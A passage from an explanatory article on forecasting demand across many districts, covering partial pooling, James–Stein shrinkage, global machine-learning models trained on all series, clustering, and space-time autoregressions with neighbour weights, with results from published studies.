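| 0.05 | 26 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 104 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 520 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

At 104 weeks, partial pooling improves on separate slopes by less than 1 per cent of s², because estimating one coefficient adds so little error. The possible gain grows with the number of coefficients. In a model with ten calendar terms, estimation error at 104 weeks would be about 10 per cent of s², and partial pooling could remove much of it if the districts have similar seasons.

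Partial pooling also adjusts to how informative each area's data are. With a τ of 0.2, a district with two years of records gets a weight of 0.85 on its own slope, while one that opened ten weeks ago would get only 0.35. A branch that has rarely changed its prices provides little evidence of how its customers respond to price, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average.

### The link to James–Stein shrinkage

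The planner can't observe τ directly. The separate estimates vary more than the true slopes do, because they also contain sampling error, and their variance is about τ² + v. With a τ of 0.05 and 104 weeks of data, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.10, twice that of the true slopes. The weight can be rewritten in terms of what the planner does observe:

w = 1 − v / (variance of the separate estimates)

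In this case, that is 1 − 0.0072/0.0097, or 0.26 as before. Apart from a small correction for the number of areas, this is *James–Stein shrinkage*. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that when three or more averages are estimated from equally noisy, normally distributed data, pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point can reduce the expected total squared error. This holds whatever the true averages are, even if they are unrelated. When the point is itself calculated from the data, as it is here, there must be at least four averages.

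The guarantee applies to the total, not to each estimate. In the case with τ = 0.05, partial pooling gives a better expected result for districts whose true slope lies within about 0.11 of the average. If the slopes are normally distributed, that covers about 97 per cent of districts. The others would do better with their own estimates, but the planner can't reliably identify them from 104 weeks of data.

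Pesaran and colleagues' version of empirical Bayes pools less than this formula because it measures heterogeneity by the variance of the separate estimates, without first subtracting the part due to sampling error. In the same case, that would raise the weight on the area's own slope from 0.26 to 0.57, which is less pooling than is ideal. They also tried a fully Bayesian method, in which the forecaster chooses the initial assumptions about the coefficients, and found that accuracy depended heavily on those assumptions.

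### How the methods performed in simulations

Pesaran and colleagues simulated 100 units with 20, 50 or 100 periods of data, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Each unit's outcome depended on its own previous value and one other input. The table shows some of their results for forecasts made when the inputs were one standard deviation from their averages. The figures are mean squared errors relative to those from separate estimation.

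| Slopes | Periods | Full pooling | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all units | 20 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Same in all units | 100 | 1.065 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Very different | 20 | 1.049 | 1.388 | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Very different | 100 | 1.572 | 1.540 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The combination is a weighted average of the separate and fully pooled forecasts, with the same weight for every unit. In the rows with very different slopes, persistence ranged from about zero to 0.99. Most planners would expect less variation among districts selling the same product, so these rows show how badly a common slope can fail.

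With equal slopes and only 20 periods, the fully pooled and fixed-effects forecasts had errors about a quarter lower than separate forecasts. With equal slopes and 100 periods, fixed effects were only 3 per cent better, and full pooling was worse than separate estimation because the units' levels differed. With very different slopes, both were much worse than separate estimation. Empirical Bayes achieved only part of the possible gain when the slopes were equal, but on average it did no worse than separate estimation in any setting.

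Pesaran and colleagues also tried a combination with a different weight for each unit. It did best when records were short, slopes varied greatly and inputs were far from their averages. In those conditions, its error was 0.786 times that of separate estimation.

### House prices in 362 American metropolitan areas

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast real house price growth one quarter ahead in 362 metropolitan areas of the United States. In a rolling-origin test, they fitted each model to the latest 60 quarters and made 128 forecasts per area between 1991 and 2023. The inputs were the area's own growth in the previous quarter and the average growth among neighbours within 100 miles, in the region and in the country.

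Even the separate models therefore used other areas' data as inputs. The comparison measures the effect of also sharing coefficients, but not how much the neighbours' data helped.

| Method | Change in average squared error | Areas improved | Areas where it was the worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients | – | – | 57% |
| Full pooling | −8% | 61% | 16% |
| Fixed effects | −6% | 59% | 25% |
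| Empirical Bayes | −10% | 94% | 0.3% |
| Combination, one weight | −8% | 94% | 0% |

The combination is again the average of the separate and fully pooled forecasts. It reduced the average error by 8 per cent, the same as full pooling alone, but it improved forecasts in 94 per cent of areas instead of 61 per cent. Full pooling made forecasts much better in some areas and worse in others, while the combination made them modestly better in most. A planner who has to supply every district would probably prefer the combination's more even gains.

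The gains are about as large as one could expect. Each separate model had five coefficients estimated from 60 observations. By the earlier rule of thumb, estimating them adds about 8 per cent of the surprise variance to the error. Removing all of this added error would reduce the total error by roughly 8 per cent, or somewhat more because the rule underestimates the added error for short records.

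Most of the benefit came when the inputs were unusual. In quarters when the inputs were close to their averages, full pooling increased the error by 16 per cent and empirical Bayes reduced it by only 4.5 per cent. This fits the theory, since a separate model's estimation errors are smallest when inputs are near their averages.

Tests for each area showed a similar difference in risk. Empirical Bayes was significantly more accurate than separate estimation in 209 areas and significantly less accurate in 2. Full pooling was significantly more accurate than separate estimation in 60 areas and significantly less accurate in 6, with no clear difference in the remaining 296.

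### Inflation in 187 price categories

The second test used monthly inflation in 187 categories of the American consumer price index. The categories are products and services instead of places, but the forecasting problem is the same, and they probably differ more than neighbouring districts do. Each model predicted a category's inflation from its inflation one, two and twelve months earlier, a common factor estimated from all the categories, and two measures from the bond market. Pesaran and colleagues fitted the models to 60 months of data at a time and produced up to 599 forecasts for each category, beginning in 1973.

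| Method | Change in average squared error | Categories improved | Categories where it was the worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients | – | – | 44% |
| Full pooling | −12% | 44% | 40% |
| Fixed effects | −12% | 51% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | −11% | 98% | 0% |
| Combination, one weight | −7% | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, separate weights | −10% | 97% | 0% |

Full pooling had the lowest average error of all the methods, yet it made the forecasts worse in more than half the categories. Categories with very variable prices dominate the average, so big gains in a few of them can hide losses in many others. In significance tests, full pooling was better than separate estimation for 35 categories and worse for 60. Empirical Bayes was better for 134 and worse for none.

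Choosing by the average alone would favor full pooling here, even though it makes forecasts worse for most products. Empirical Bayes improves nearly every category, with an average gain about one percentage point smaller. Separate estimation ranked last most often in both applications, so avoiding pooling because areas differ is not the safe option.

### Sharing a weekly pattern when sales are sparse

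Many areas or products have no sales on most days, which makes their seasonal patterns very hard to estimate. Suppose that, in a daily version of the invented example, each district sells an average of half a pack per day. Over two years, a district sells about 52 packs on 104 Mondays. Chance variation in a count of that size is about 7 packs, so the district's estimate of its average Monday demand has a standard error of about 14 per cent. Together, the 300 districts sell about 15,600 packs on Mondays, and if their sales vary independently, the standard error of the combined estimate is only 0.8 per cent.

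The combined estimate is much more precise, but the district may have a different weekly pattern. If districts' true Monday effects typically differ from the common one by 10 per cent, partial pooling gives the district's own estimate a weight of about a third.

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) develops a method of this kind for supermarkets. The data include daily sales of 179 products in one store over 2,192 days. Every day, the supermarket needs forecasts for each of the next 14 days. Some products sell dozens of units a day, while others often sell none. A linear model with normally distributed errors is unsuitable for the slow sellers, partly because it gives some probability to negative sales.

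Their model for a single product has two parts. The first gives the probability that the product sells on a given day. The second gives the number of units sold if it does, as one plus a random count from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts of independent events. Each part can have its own inputs, such as the day of the week, price, promotions and holidays, and its coefficients can change gradually over time. A promotion may therefore raise the chance of a sale without changing how many units the store sells on days with sales.

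The second part can use only days on which the product sold. Over the full six years of daily data, a product that sells on one day in ten would provide about 219 such days, or about 31 for each day of the week. That may be too few to estimate a weekly pattern that changes over time.

To get around this, Berry and West estimate the pattern from aggregate sales, where it is much clearer, and use that estimate in each product's model. Each product also has *random effects*, which let it deviate from this shared pattern by its own amount. The purpose is similar to that of partial pooling, but the shared information comes from a model of the aggregate rather than an average of separate estimates.

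The method also keeps computation manageable. A full joint model of hundreds of products usually requires long simulations, which are hard to repeat every day. Berry and West instead update the aggregate model, pass its pattern to the product models, and then update those separately and in parallel. Each new product requires one more small model and doesn't enlarge the others.

A planner could do the same with districts instead of products, estimating the weekly pattern from regional sales and keeping a separate level for each district. The choice of aggregate matters because districts with high sales dominate the total. If office districts buy mostly on weekdays and holiday resorts mostly at weekends, their combined sales may show almost no weekly pattern, and a forecast based on them would be wrong for both. The planner would then need one aggregate for each type of district.

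## Training one machine-learning model on all areas

In partial pooling, the planner chooses the model's form in advance, such as a level and a slope. A machine-learning model can find patterns that nobody specified, such as a holiday raising demand only after a quiet week. But it needs far more data than one district's 104 weekly figures, so planners usually train a global model, which is a single model fitted to data from all areas. Once trained, it can still forecast each area with only that area's history as input.

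### Turning area series into one training table

The planner cuts each area's demand series into overlapping windows. Each window becomes one row of a table, with several weeks of past demand as inputs and the following week's demand as the target. The rows from all areas go into the same table. The four rows below come from an invented supplier that uses three-week windows. In an average week, it sells 200 packs in district A and 20 in district B.

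| District | Three weeks before | Two weeks before | One week before | Holiday in target week | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.20 | no | 1.10 |
| A | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.10 | no | 1.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.25 | yes | 1.50 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 | no | 1.15 |

The planner divides each demand figure by the district's own average, so that large districts don't dominate the fit, as they can in a pooled regression. The planner calculates this average from data before the forecast origin and multiplies the finished forecast by it.

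Scaling also hides useful information, such as how close a district is to the capacity of its depot. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the effect of scaling with a neural network on many data sets. They used the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides a model's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the historical data. Scaling the series reduced the MASE by 5 per cent but raised the error in original units by 2 per cent. When they also gave the network each series' scale as an input, the MASE was still 5 per cent lower than without scaling, and the error in original units was slightly lower too.

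With 12-week windows, the invented supplier's 300 districts and 104 weeks of data give 92 rows per district, or 27,600 in all. Successive rows share 11 of their 12 demand figures, so they hold less information than the same number of independent rows would. A 52-week window would include demand in the same week last year but would leave only 52 rows per district. Calendar inputs, such as the week of the year, holidays and school terms, can represent the season without losing those rows.

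The planner can also add the district's identity as an input, so that the model can treat districts differently. In a linear model where identity can change every coefficient, this is the same as fitting a separate model for each district, which undoes the sharing. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the winner's report from the VN2 retail forecasting competition, warns that store and product identifiers usually don't carry over to new stores or products. Broader categories do carry over, such as the region or the type of town.

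To forecast more than one week ahead, the planner can feed each forecast back into the model as if it were the latest demand, or train a different model for each horizon.

### How boosted trees and neural networks use the table

A decision tree splits the rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target week has a holiday and whether last week's demand was above 1.1. Its forecast for a new row is the average target of the training rows with the same answers. *Boosted trees* are a long sequence of small trees. The first forecast is the average target over the whole table. The next tree splits the rows into groups with similar remaining errors, and the algorithm adds a fraction of each group's average error to the forecast. If the forecasts for holiday rows are 0.30 too low on average and the fraction is a tenth, they rise by 0.03. After hundreds of steps, the model might forecast 1.15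 for one combination of inputs, which means 230 packs in district A and 23 in B.

Tree models can't extrapolate beyond the range of the targets in their training data, as Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) explain in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*. If demand in a district reaches 1.8 times its average for the first time, a tree model trained on that district alone has no similar rows to learn from, but other districts' data may include some. Tree models also depend heavily on the inputs the planner prepares, such as recent averages or the number of days since a promotion.

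A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, passes the sums through a nonlinear function and repeats this over several layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on rows from all districts. A *recurrent* network processes the weeks in order and updates a set of internal numbers after each one. Its weights are the same for every district, but the internal numbers depend on each district's own history.

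DeepAR, a recurrent network that Amazon introduced in 2018, produces a probability distribution instead of a single figure. To forecast several days, it draws a random value from the first day's distribution, uses that value as an input for the second day, and so on. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 possible futures, which the planner can use to calculate an average and a range.

### One function can reproduce the forecasts of separate models

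Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that a single function for all areas can produce the same forecasts as a separate model for each, even if the series aren't similar. A method that fits separate models produces a finite list of forecasts, one for each history. A single function can reproduce that list by matching each complete history to its forecast, like a lookup table. This would fail only if two areas had identical histories but different forecasts, which can't happen because the same method gives the same forecast from the same data.

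It does assume that the function reads the whole history. Two districts may have had the same demand for the past 12 weeks but different demand before that. Separate models can give them different forecasts, but a global model with a 12-week window must give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need longer windows than separate models.

The inputs must also include past values of the series. If temperature were the only input, no single function could forecast both ice cream and umbrella sales.

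The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. The more functions an algorithm can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that fits the history by luck. For errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there is a standard limit on how far the average error on new data can exceed the error on the fitted data:

gap < √[(ln(number of candidate functions) + ln(2/δ)) / (2 × number of observations)]

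This holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are K areas with N observations each, and each separate model is chosen from H functions. There are H^K combinations of models, so the first logarithm is K × ln(H). The total number of observations is N × K, so the K cancels and adding areas hardly reduces the gap. For a global model, the number of candidate functions does not depend on K, so the gap shrinks as areas are added.

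The invented supplier has 300 districts and 104 weeks of data. With δ at 5 per cent and 1,000 candidate functions per district, the limit for separate models is 0.18. The limit for a global model is 0.013 with 1,000 candidates and only 0.06 with 10^100. The two limits are equal when the global model has 10^900 candidates. Similarly, 300 separate models with five coefficients each are about as complex as one global model with 1,500 coefficients. The planner can use this extra complexity for longer windows, nonlinear terms or a more flexible type of model.

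### What the proof does not promise

The proof shows that a suitable global function exists, but not that a training algorithm will find it. The limit applies only to the gap, not to how well the global model fits the history, so a model can have a small gap and still forecast badly because it is too simple. The comparison also concerns the average over all areas. For any one area, a separate model of the same type has the better worst-case guarantee, because it only has to fit that area.

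The limit also assumes that the series are independent. Common shocks violate this assumption, so 300 districts provide much less evidence than 300 independent series would, just as they do for a pooled slope.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that simple global models nevertheless did well on most of their data sets. One set contained two years of daily withdrawals at 111 cash machines in England, and a single linear regression on past values forecast them better than separate models did. On 617 monthly series from an early forecasting competition, a global regression with 25 coefficients beat separate models with about 1,600 in total. Across four collections of competition data, the separate models fitted the history better but lost more accuracy on new data, as the theory predicts.

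They also trained global models on all 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, which mixes hourly to yearly data from unrelated fields, using only the last 12 values as inputs. These models were less accurate than separate ARIMA models, a standard family of autoregressive models. The error (MASE) was 0.928 for a global linear model and 0.815 for a global neural network, against 0.762 for ARIMA. Training a different network for each data frequency reduced the error to 0.763, and a single network given the frequency and other characteristics of each series as inputs reached 0.760. Most of the global network's disadvantage therefore came from lacking information about the type of series.

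### Where global models lost in simulations

In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara used artificial data to vary the conditions one at a time. They generated series from five processes, ranging from a simple autoregression to chaotic equations. To vary similarity, they either gave all series the same coefficients or gave each series its own. They also varied the length of the series and increased their number from 1 to 100. The models ranged from linear regressions to boosted trees and neural networks, and they averaged each result over 100 or 1,000 generated data sets.

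The table shows some of their results for 100 series. The errors are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The errors are comparable only within a row. Where a type of model had several versions, the table gives the error of the best one.

| Process | Coefficients | Periods | Separate models | Pooled linear | Boosted trees | Recurrent network |
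|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | same | 18 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Linear | same | 180 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| Linear | different | 180 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Seasonal linear | different | 240 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Switches at a threshold | same | 60 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Switches at a threshold | different | 240 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 | 25.9 |

Separate models were more accurate when demand followed a simple linear rule, the rule differed between series and each series was long. In the third row, the best global model had an error 5 per cent higher than the best separate model. Boosted trees did worst there, so flexibility alone didn't make up for the differences between series. In the last two rows, the process switches between two linear rules when the series crosses a threshold. The global trees and networks were more accurate than separate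 models there, even when every series had its own coefficients. On the last row's data, separate models of exactly the right form had an error of 29.1, higher than any in the table, because 240 periods were too few to estimate them well.

Adding more series improved the global models but not the separate ones. With series of 18 periods, a separate regression on two past values was best when there were few series, but the pooled regression did better than it as more were added. When the series were short and their coefficients differed, a pooled regression on ten past values also did better than separate regressions on the same number of past values.

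These losses probably overstate the danger for a planner whose districts all buy the same product, since the coefficients in the simulations differed at random. The separate models also had the right form in the linear cases, which a planner can rarely be sure of. On the other hand, the simulated series had no common shocks. Such shocks would make the global models' extra data less valuable.

In another experiment, Hewamalage and colleagues mixed series from four versions of a chaotic process and gave the models a label for the version each series followed. The label reduced the recurrent network's error from 38.3 to 36.7 and the boosted trees' error from 37.4 to 37.1. The pooled linear model did not improve. Training time differed much more than accuracy. For one data set of 100 series, the boosted trees took 10 seconds, the separate linear models about two minutes and the recurrent network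 three hours.

### The M5 competition and groups of similar series

Entrants in the M5 competition of 2020 forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores across three American states, a total of 30,490 series. The winner and many other top entrants used LightGBM, a program for boosted trees. Combinations of different methods also ranked near the top, as *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) notes. Global models have since become standard in retail forecasting, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025).

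The competition didn't show whether it is better to train on all the series or on smaller groups of similar ones. Oliveira and Ramos (2023) tested this on the same data in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*. They trained DeepAR once on all the series, then on groups defined by state, store, product department and combinations of these, 154 models in all. The squared-error measure in the table is the root mean squared error, scaled the same way as the MASE.

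| Training groups | Number of models | MASE | Scaled root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series together | 1 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
| By state | 3 | 0.564 | 0.781 |
| By department | 7 | 0.559 | 0.781 |
| By store | 10 | 0.560 | 0.782 |
| By state and department | 21 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
| By store and department | 70 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| Average over nine ways of grouping | 154 | 0.558 | 0.776 |
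| Separate ARIMA | 30,490 | 0.798 | 0.934 |
| Separate exponential smoothing | 30,490 | 0.808 | 0.929 |

The choice between global and separate models mattered far more than the choice of groups. The separate models' errors were about 40 per cent higher than the global model's on the absolute measure and 19 per cent higher on the squared measure. The 40 per cent figure may partly reflect the many days without sales, since absolute error tends to be lowest for forecasts near the median, which is often zero.

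Grouping reduced the absolute error by at most 3.6 per cent and the squared error by only 0.2 per cent. With 70 groups, the squared error was slightly higher than with no grouping. Oliveira and Ramos conclude that the series in narrower groups are more alike, but each model has less data. Averaging the forecasts from all the groupings gave the lowest squared error, so a planner may gain more by combining several groupings than by searching for the best one.

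All the results come from a single forecast origin, so small differences between groupings could change in another month. The separate models also used only past sales, so adding prices and holidays might narrow the gap. A planner with weekly data can't assume that 21 groups would be a good number. The smallest M5 group had 149 series of 1,941 days, about nine times as many observations as the invented supplier has in all 300 districts.

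### Making a global model less general

A global model that is too general gives similar forecasts for areas that behave differently. One remedy is to give each area some parameters of its own. The winner of the M4 competition did this by combining exponential smoothing, which had separate parameters for each series, with a recurrent network shared by many series. Another remedy is to train a global model and then continue training a copy on one area's data. Ahmadi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on electricity demand, note that this usually improves forecasts but can make them worse if the local data are poor.

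The planner can also sort the areas into clusters and train one model per cluster. In *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020) clustered series in several ways, some based on characteristics such as trend and variability and others on the shape of the series. Because any single clustering may put a series in the wrong group, they repeated the clustering with two to seven clusters and averaged the six forecasts for each series.

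In an *ensemble of specialists*, each of several models starts by training on a random half of the series. The algorithm then assigns every series to the two models that forecast it best on held-back data, retrains the models, and repeats these steps until the average error starts to rise. The final forecast for each series is the average of the forecasts from its two best models.

The simplest remedy tested was to average the forecasts of a global model and separate models. The table gives symmetric percentage errors for six of the eight data sets. It uses the clusters based on similar shapes, and the last column gives the errors when the forecasts of one global network and two separate models are averaged.

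| Data | Series | Better of two separate models | One global network | Clustered networks | Global and separate averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, half-hourly | 300 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Household electricity, monthly | 1,405 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 427 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 14.3 |
| Hospital patients, monthly | 767 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 17.4 |
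| Wikipedia visits, daily | 997 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Mixed M4 series, monthly | 48,000 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 12.7 |

The single network was less accurate than the better separate model on five of the eight data sets, including the tourism and hospital data. Clustering usually improved the network's forecasts but made them worse for tourism and Wikipedia. Averaging global and separate forecasts gave the lowest error on every data set except Wikipedia, where the separate models were poor.

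Some of that gain may come from averaging any two different forecasts. A combination of only separate models, weighted using all the series, had errors of 17.1 on the hospital data and 12.6 on the M4 data, slightly lower than the averages that included the network. On the monthly electricity and tourism data, the same combination had errors of 26.3 and 14.9, so including the global network did reduce the error there.

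The type of global model can matter more than clustering. On the monthly electricity data, one pooled linear regression had an error of 24.1, compared with the network's 26.8, and clustering barely changed the regression's error. On the Wikipedia data, the same kind of regression had an error of 131.9, almost three times the network's.

Clustering also makes the overall model more flexible, whether or not the series in a cluster are alike. Montero-Manso and Hyndman improved global linear models in most cases by splitting data sets into ten random groups. On the M4 data, Godahewa and colleagues reduced the error from 14.2 to 14.0 by averaging networks trained on random clusters, and to 13.7 by using clusters of series with similar characteristics. Similarity therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

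### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent test for area demand is a 2025 study of electricity use in Alberta, Canada, by Ahmadi and colleagues. It covers residential, commercial and industrial customers at several levels of the transmission network, down to the points where power leaves it. Global models based on trees or on averages of similar past cases consistently beat separate models of the same type. Global linear models and neural networks had more trouble combining shared and local patterns, and often needed clustering. The study proposes choosing clusters to suit the model. For a linear model, the planner fits a separate regression for each area and groups areas with similar coefficients. For trees, the planner groups areas by their inputs, giving more weight to those that matter most in the global model.

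*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also cites studies of retail, electricity, water and gas demand in which global models were the most accurate. Because it cites only successes, it doesn't show how often global models do worse, and is less help to a planner deciding when to avoid them.

In *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026), which covers products that often have no sales, separate models beat DLinear, a simple global network, on a squared-error measure in three of five data sets. But TiDE, a more complex global network, beat the separate models on every measure on the M5 data, which has many long and fairly stable series.

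The ranking also depended on which part of the demand distribution was being forecast. Global models were generally better at forecasting high quantiles, such as the level that demand should exceed only one time in twenty. A planner who sets stock by such a level may prefer the global model even in districts where a separate model gives a better average forecast.

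## Adding neighbours' recent demand to each area's model

A shared coefficient or a global model lets a district's forecast benefit from other districts' histories, but a surge in a neighbouring district last week still doesn't change that forecast. To use the surge, the planner has to add other districts' recent demand to the model as an input. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how they limit the number of coefficients required.

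### From 90,000 coefficients to two

In a full vector autoregression, every district's past can affect every other district:

demand in district i next week = a(i,1) × demand in district 1 this week + … + a(i,300) × demand in district 300 this week + surprise

That makes 300 coefficients per district and 90,000 in total. The invented supplier has only 104 weeks of data, so least squares has no unique solution. Using a second week of past demand would double both coefficient counts.

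Even when a solution exists, the forecasts can be very poor. *Spatio-temporal modeling of yellow taxi demands in New York City* (Safikhani, Kamga and colleagues, 2017) forecasts taxi pick-ups in 39 zip codes at 15-minute intervals. With one day of data, a full vector autoregression with 1,521 coefficients had six times the squared error of separate models with one coefficient each.

The table shows how many coefficients the alternatives need when each uses one week of past demand and the calendar pattern is already subtracted.

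| Model | Inputs to each district's equation | Coefficients for 300 districts |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector autoregression | every district's demand | 90,000 |
| Lasso | every district's demand, with most coefficients set to zero | depends on the data |
| Space-time autoregression | own demand and one average of neighbours' demand | 2 if shared, 600 if separate |
| One-factor model | own demand and one national average | 600 |
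| Global vector autoregression | own demand and the neighbours' average, this week's and last week's | 900 |

**Space-time autoregression** replaces the 299 other districts with one spatial lag:

demand next week = φ × own demand this week + ψ × spatial lag this week + surprise

The weights in this average come from the district's row in the *weight matrix*, a table of how much each district counts as a neighbour of every other. Each row usually adds up to one. If φ and ψ are positive, deviations die out only if φ + ψ is below one.

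In an invented variant of the 300-district example, φ and ψ are both 0.4 and each district has four neighbours. One district's demand was 20 packs above its usual level this week. The planner could weight its neighbours equally or by the share of visiting customers who come from each.

| Neighbour | Packs above usual | Equal weight | Weight by customer trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
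| East | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| South | −10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| West | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Spatial lag | | 15 | 30 |

With equal weights, next week's forecast is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 15, or 14 packs above usual. With the trip weights, it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 30, or 20. A model without neighbours would have a persistence of about 0.45 and forecast 9. To forecast two weeks ahead, the planner first needs next week's forecasts for all four neighbours, and each of those depends on that area's own neighbours.

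The planner can estimate one ψ for the whole country or one for each district. If the four neighbours' deviations are unrelated to each other and to the district's own, a separate ψ has to be at least about 0.17 for its benefit to outweigh the error of estimating it from 104 weeks. If 300 such districts share one ψ, the threshold is about 0.01. A weak spillover may therefore be worth including only if the districts share its coefficient.

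**The lasso** keeps all 300 inputs in each equation but chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, more coefficients become exactly zero. The planner chooses λ by testing several values on later data not used in the fit. The lasso needs no map, but it too can pick up chance correlations. Safikhani and colleagues combined it with a map by grouping neighbours into rings, with adjoining areas in the first ring and the areas next to those in the second. One of their versions penalises distant rings more heavily.

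**A factor model** summarises the other districts by one or a few movements that they share:

demand next week = φ × own demand this week + loading × common factor this week + surprise

The loading measures how strongly a district responds to the factor. The simplest factor is the average deviation across all districts. Principal component analysis instead calculates the weighted average that accounts for the most variation across all the series. A factor suits weather or an epidemic that affects the whole country, which econometricians call *strong* dependence. A spatial lag suits effects that fade with distance, which they call *weak* dependence. Both can be present in the same data, and *Engle-Granger Representation in Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ditzen and Holly, 2024) uses a separate process for each.

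**The global vector autoregression**, which the economist Hashem Pesaran and co-authors proposed in 2004, gives each area its own equation and its own coefficients:

demand this week = α × own demand last week + π₀ × neighbours' average this week + π₁ × neighbours' average last week + surprise

π₀ makes forecasting difficult because the planner doesn't yet know the neighbours' demand in the week being forecast. Solving all 300 equations together avoids this problem, but Schanne, Wapler and Weyh (2008), in *Regional unemployment forecasts with spatial interdependencies*, cite earlier work showing that such forecasts are typically less precise than those from a model without the same-week term. They therefore left the term out, which gives a space-time autoregression with separate coefficients for each area.

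### Choosing the weights

The planner usually fixes the weight matrix before fitting the model, so a poor choice makes ψ look small even when spillovers are large.

Border weights give every adjoining area the same weight and all other areas zero. This assumes that a border crossed by a motorway matters as much as one along a mountain ridge, and that any influence from further away passes through the areas in between. Islands have no land borders, so the planner has to choose neighbours for them.

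Distance weights get smaller the farther apart two areas' centres are, and the planner has to choose how quickly. Schanne and colleagues used e^(−d), with d in kilometres. If one neighbour's centre is 30 kilometres away and another's is 35, the nearer one gets 99.3 per cent of their combined weight. The formula includes every district in the country, but the nearest often gets almost all the weight. With e^(−d/30), the two neighbours in the example would split their combined weight 54 to 46.

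Weights based on travel flows come closest to describing a spillover of customers, and they can differ by direction. A small town's row might give a nearby city a weight of 0.7, while the city's row gives the town 0.02. Using these weights assumes that extra demand follows the same routes as ordinary trips, and those routes can change. Safikhani and colleagues describe a traffic model for Beijing that updates its weights from the latest shares of cars turning each way at junctions. Schanne and colleagues prefer borders and distances partly because they stay constant and don't need to be forecast.

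Weights based on past similarity are larger for areas whose demand has moved together. They can link distant areas, which map-based weights would miss. As in the earlier check for useful information, the planner should measure similarity with the independent models' errors instead of demand itself. In a test, the planner must recalculate the weights at every forecast origin, using only data from before that origin.

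The units of demand also matter. If demand is measured in packs, a city's fluctuations dominate the spatial lag of the town next to it. This makes sense when customers cross the boundary, since 50 extra customers buy 50 extra packs wherever they live. If the city's demand is useful only as a sign of the weather, percentage deviations are more suitable.

Chomon and Ziel (2026), in *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting*, estimate separate coefficients for each electricity market within a chosen number of transmission links of the one being forecast, instead of using fixed weights. They argue that one weight matrix for all of Europe could be misleading because the influence of neighbours varies with place, hour and season. Estimating so many coefficients requires far more data than the invented supplier has.

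### What ignoring neighbours does to a national total

Giacomini and Granger (2002), in *Aggregation of Space-Time Processes*, studied how best to forecast a national total when demand in each region depends partly on demand in neighbouring regions. They compared forecasting the total directly with adding up regional forecasts made in one of three ways: with a separate model for each region, a full vector autoregression or a space-time autoregression.

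If the planner knew all the coefficients, the vector autoregression would be at least as good as any other method. With estimated coefficients, its squared error for the total of k regions is approximately

k × s² + k² × s²/T

where s² is the variance of each region's surprises and T is the number of periods. The second term is the cost of estimating the coefficients. With 64 regions and 200 periods, it adds 32 per cent to the error. The space-time autoregression avoids nearly all of this cost because it has only two coefficients.

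Giacomini and Granger simulated grids of up to 16 regions. *Aggregation of regional economic time series with different spatial correlation structures* (Arbia, Bee and Espa) extended the simulations to 64 regions, with each model fitted to 200 periods and tested on the next 100. The table shows how often each method had the lowest error when φ was 0.1. Its figure for the vector autoregression combines two versions, one of which drops insignificant coefficients.

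| Regions | ψ | Total forecast directly | Separate models | Vector autoregression | Space-time autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 18% | 13% | 17% | 53% |
| 16 | 0.45 | 16% | 0% | 14% | 71% |
| 49 | 0.10 | 17% | 9% | 5% | 70% |
| 49 | 0.45 | 19% | 0% | 1% | 80% |
| 64 | 0.10 | 29% | 28% | 0% | 42% |
| 64 | 0.45 | 17% | 25% | 1% | 57% |

The space-time model performed best most often in every case, but it had an advantage because the data were simulated from a model of exactly that form and it used the correct weight matrix. The theory does not predict the jump in the success of separate models at 64 regions.

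Giacomini and Granger conclude that ignoring spatial correlation makes forecasts highly inaccurate even when the correlation is weak. That conclusion concerns the total, and it doesn't carry over to individual regions. On a large grid where each region has four neighbours, one can calculate the loss from using only each region's latest demand, leaving estimation error aside:

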